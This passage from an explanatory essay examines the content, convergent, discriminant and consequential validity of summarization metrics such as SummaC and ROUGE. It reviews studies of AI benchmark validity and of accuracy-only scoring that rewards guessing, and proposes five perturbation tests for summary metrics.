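Content validity is the extent to which a measure captures the whole construct and nothing else. Income, for example, is an incomplete measure of socioeconomic status because it leaves out wealth and education. SummaC has fairly good content validity as a measure of consistency because it checks every summary sentence against the source, though it can miss support spread over several source sentences. It has much less content validity as a measure of overall quality because it doesn't penalize omissions, vagueness or incoherence. ROUGE responds to omissions, but it compares words instead of facts, so a summary that reverses the result of a tennis match can get a perfect ROUGE-1 score.

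Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated. SummaC agreed moderately well with human labels for consistency, and ROUGE's correlation with the DUC judges reached 0.99. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. A tool that treats arrests as crimes will probably agree with other tools that do the same, although the police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones. Similarly, two entailment metrics would probably both give "The hotel was a building" a high score. The warning also applies to ROUGE's correlation with the DUC judges, because they compared summaries with a reference, just as ROUGE does.

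A measure has discriminant validity if it correlates with measures of other constructs only as much as the constructs themselves are related. SummaC correlates similarly with fluency and faithfulness on the Amazon summaries, and ROUGE-2 agrees more closely with consistency than with relevance on SummEval. Both results raise doubts about discriminant validity, but neither proves that the metric is invalid, because systems that do well on one quality often do well on others. Still, a positive correlation with one rating is not enough to establish which quality a metric measures.

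Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a measure. Jacobs and Wallach report that teacher ratings encouraged teachers to "teach to the test" and led schools to manipulate their scores. Training on ROUGE alone had a similar effect, but the entailment reward that Roit and colleagues used mostly improved their model's summaries, so researchers must judge consequential validity for each use of a metric.

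### Reviews of AI benchmarks

Many AI benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem. They divide the work into four successive levels: a broad idea, an explicit definition, an instrument such as a scoring program, and the measurements. They think machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument.

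For hotel reviews, the broad idea is a "good summary", which might be defined as one that reports what many guests thought and helps a reader choose between hotels. Someone who uses SummaC without first defining a good summary never has to decide whether it should help the reader. A written definition also lets people who book hotels object to it, which they could hardly do by reading the metric's code.

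Wallach and colleagues also say that testing a metric on labelled data, which some researchers think is enough, covers only one very narrow kind of validity. SummaC's benchmark is an example, because every label in it was about consistency.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) estimated how common such gaps are. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced suitable language-model benchmarks.

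| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the 78.2% of benchmarks that had a definition, 47.8% had a contested one, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design was closer to what users want. As *EvalSafetyGap* notes, the low figure for statistics doesn't mean that all reported differences are noise, but it does mean that readers can't tell which ones are.

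When two experts coded the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including many leaderboards.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks measure different things, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. BBQ, a social bias benchmark scored by accuracy, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model could get this wrong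 through prejudice or poor reasoning.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Benchmarks that used a language model as judge produced especially similar rankings. Agreement between two judge-based metrics for summaries is therefore a reason for caution, because it may reflect preferences that the judges share.

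Desai and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that a benchmark is invalid. They did not control for general ability, which could make strong models do well on everything. A broad concept such as safety may also have parts that needn't correlate.

According to two other papers, correlations between pairs of benchmarks are not enough. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends statistical models that separate a shared ability from the errors of individual tests. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers first need a theory of how abilities relate to one another. Even a simple theory of summaries makes testable predictions, such as that deleting a useful fact should make a summary less informative but no less well supported.

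### Scores that reward guessing

Support scores favour systems that say little. Many question-answering benchmarks have the opposite fault of rewarding guesses, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an unsure model can expect a higher score if it always guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

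The two kinds of score give an uncertain model opposite incentives. Suppose the model's best guess for someone's birthday is 30 September, but it is confident only that the birthday is in autumn. Scoring by correct answers favours "30 September", since only an exact date can earn the point. A support score favours "in autumn", and "on some day of the year" would be even safer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from its results, and the bottom row shows an invented model that answers one very easy question and declines the rest. Precision here is the share of attempted answers that are correct, the closest equivalent of a support score.

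| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Precision | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21.1% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% | −4.8 |
| One safe answer | 0.02% | 0% | 99.98% | 100% | 0.02 |

Counting correct answers ranks o4-mini first, although it was wrong on more than three-quarters of the questions. Precision ranks the model that answers almost no questions first. Subtracting a point for each error also ranks that model first, because both real models gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

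Penalties can still be useful if the size is right. If a model has a probability p of being correct and an error costs L points, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, when it is above 75%. With an average support score, the threshold is the summary's current average. If a summary scores 0.95, the system needs more than 95% confidence in any further claim, however useful.

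Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can use it to decide when to guess. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, passing o4-mini's 20.2%. The original accuracy gap between the two models apparently reflected willingness to guess more than knowledge, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

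Scoring by accuracy alone can also discourage developers from reducing errors. In one experiment, models answered each question twice and declined to answer if their two responses disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule that subtracted one point for each wrong answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so good results when the rule is stated may not carry over to ordinary use.

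### Five tests for a summary metric

The failures of SummaC, prevalence and ROUGE suggest five tests that take little effort to run. They are a proposal, not an established standard. Four of them change the summary or its source in a known way and check whether the score moves as it should.

In an invented example, a summary of a Paris hotel has three true sentences, which say that the staff are friendly, the rooms are small and a Metro station on line 7 is one block away. A support metric gives them 0.98, 0.94 and 0.72 and averages the scores.

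| Text scored | Support score | What a measure of usefulness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 0.88 | |
| "The hotel was a building" | 1.00 | Fall to almost zero |
| Original without the Metro sentence | 0.96 | Fall |
| Original plus "The hotel has rooms" (0.99) | 0.91 | Stay the same or fall |
| Original, checked against another hotel's reviews | 0.60 | Fall sharply |

A good first test is to score a constant summary, which is the same text for every input. If a competent system doesn't beat it, the metric rewards trivial or generic statements. The test needs more than one constant, because "The hotel was a building" and "The rooms are clean and comfortable" exposed flaws in different metrics. ROUGE would give both a low score just because they are short, so a fair test of ROUGE needs about 80 words of stock praise.

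The next test is to delete the most specific sentence that a person has confirmed is true and useful. This confirmation is needed because deleting a false sentence should raise the score. If the score rises when a true and useful sentence is deleted, the metric rewards omission. ROUGE's F1 score will usually fall if the reference summary includes the deleted details and rise if it doesn't, so the result depends heavily on what the reference's writer chose to include.

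Appending a trivial sentence to a summary tests whether a metric rewards padding. The addition should never raise the score. If it does, the metric usually averages over sentences or counts claims without measuring what they add. The test is worth repeating with a redundant sentence and a content-free one, since a filter for one kind of padding may miss the others. It should also include a summary with a known error, to check that padding doesn't hide the error.

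Another test is to swap summaries between sources. A summary of one hotel should score much lower against the reviews of another, or, for ROUGE, against the other hotel's reference summary. The two hotels should be similar, perhaps in the same city and price range, since almost any metric can separate a Paris hotel from a ski lodge. Names should be removed first, because they could cause the whole drop. If even detailed human summaries keep their scores after the swap, the metric is failing to distinguish between sources. If only one system's summaries keep their scores, that system is probably writing generic summaries.

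Finally, reporting coverage beside support reveals omissions, which a support score doesn't penalize. If the reviews contain five important facts and the Paris summary includes three, its coverage is 0.6. Removing the Metro sentence lowers that to 0.4, and "The hotel was a building" has a coverage of 0. Someone still has to decide which facts are important, and the summaries need a length limit, because a copy of all the reviews would get full marks on both measures.

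Publishing coverage scores may change little if a leaderboard still ranks systems by support. Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about hallucination tests, which they think cannot outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests.

### Must a metric pass every test?

A reasonable objection is that a diagnostic metric has a narrower purpose. Even a perfect support metric would fail the constant-summary and deletion tests, because a trivial sentence can be fully supported, and deleting a sentence from a fully supported summary leaves the score at 1. Changing the metric to pass these tests would make it a worse diagnostic, because a low score could then mean either that a statement was false or that it was trivial.

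Bean and colleagues similarly don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist for benchmark designers, but they ask designers to explain the ones they skip. The same rule would suit summary metrics. A metric meant only to detect unsupported statements can skip the constant-summary and deleted-sentence tests. It should still pass the swap test when the summary contains specific claims, and padding in the summary should not make it miss an error.

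The exemption applies only to the narrow use. Wallach and colleagues say that researchers must check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Ranking summarization systems by SummaC, or training a system to raise its SummaC score, is a new use, so the skipped tests then matter. A researcher can either change the metric or report it with another that measures what the first one misses, as Bhaskar and colleagues did when they measured genericity separately from support.
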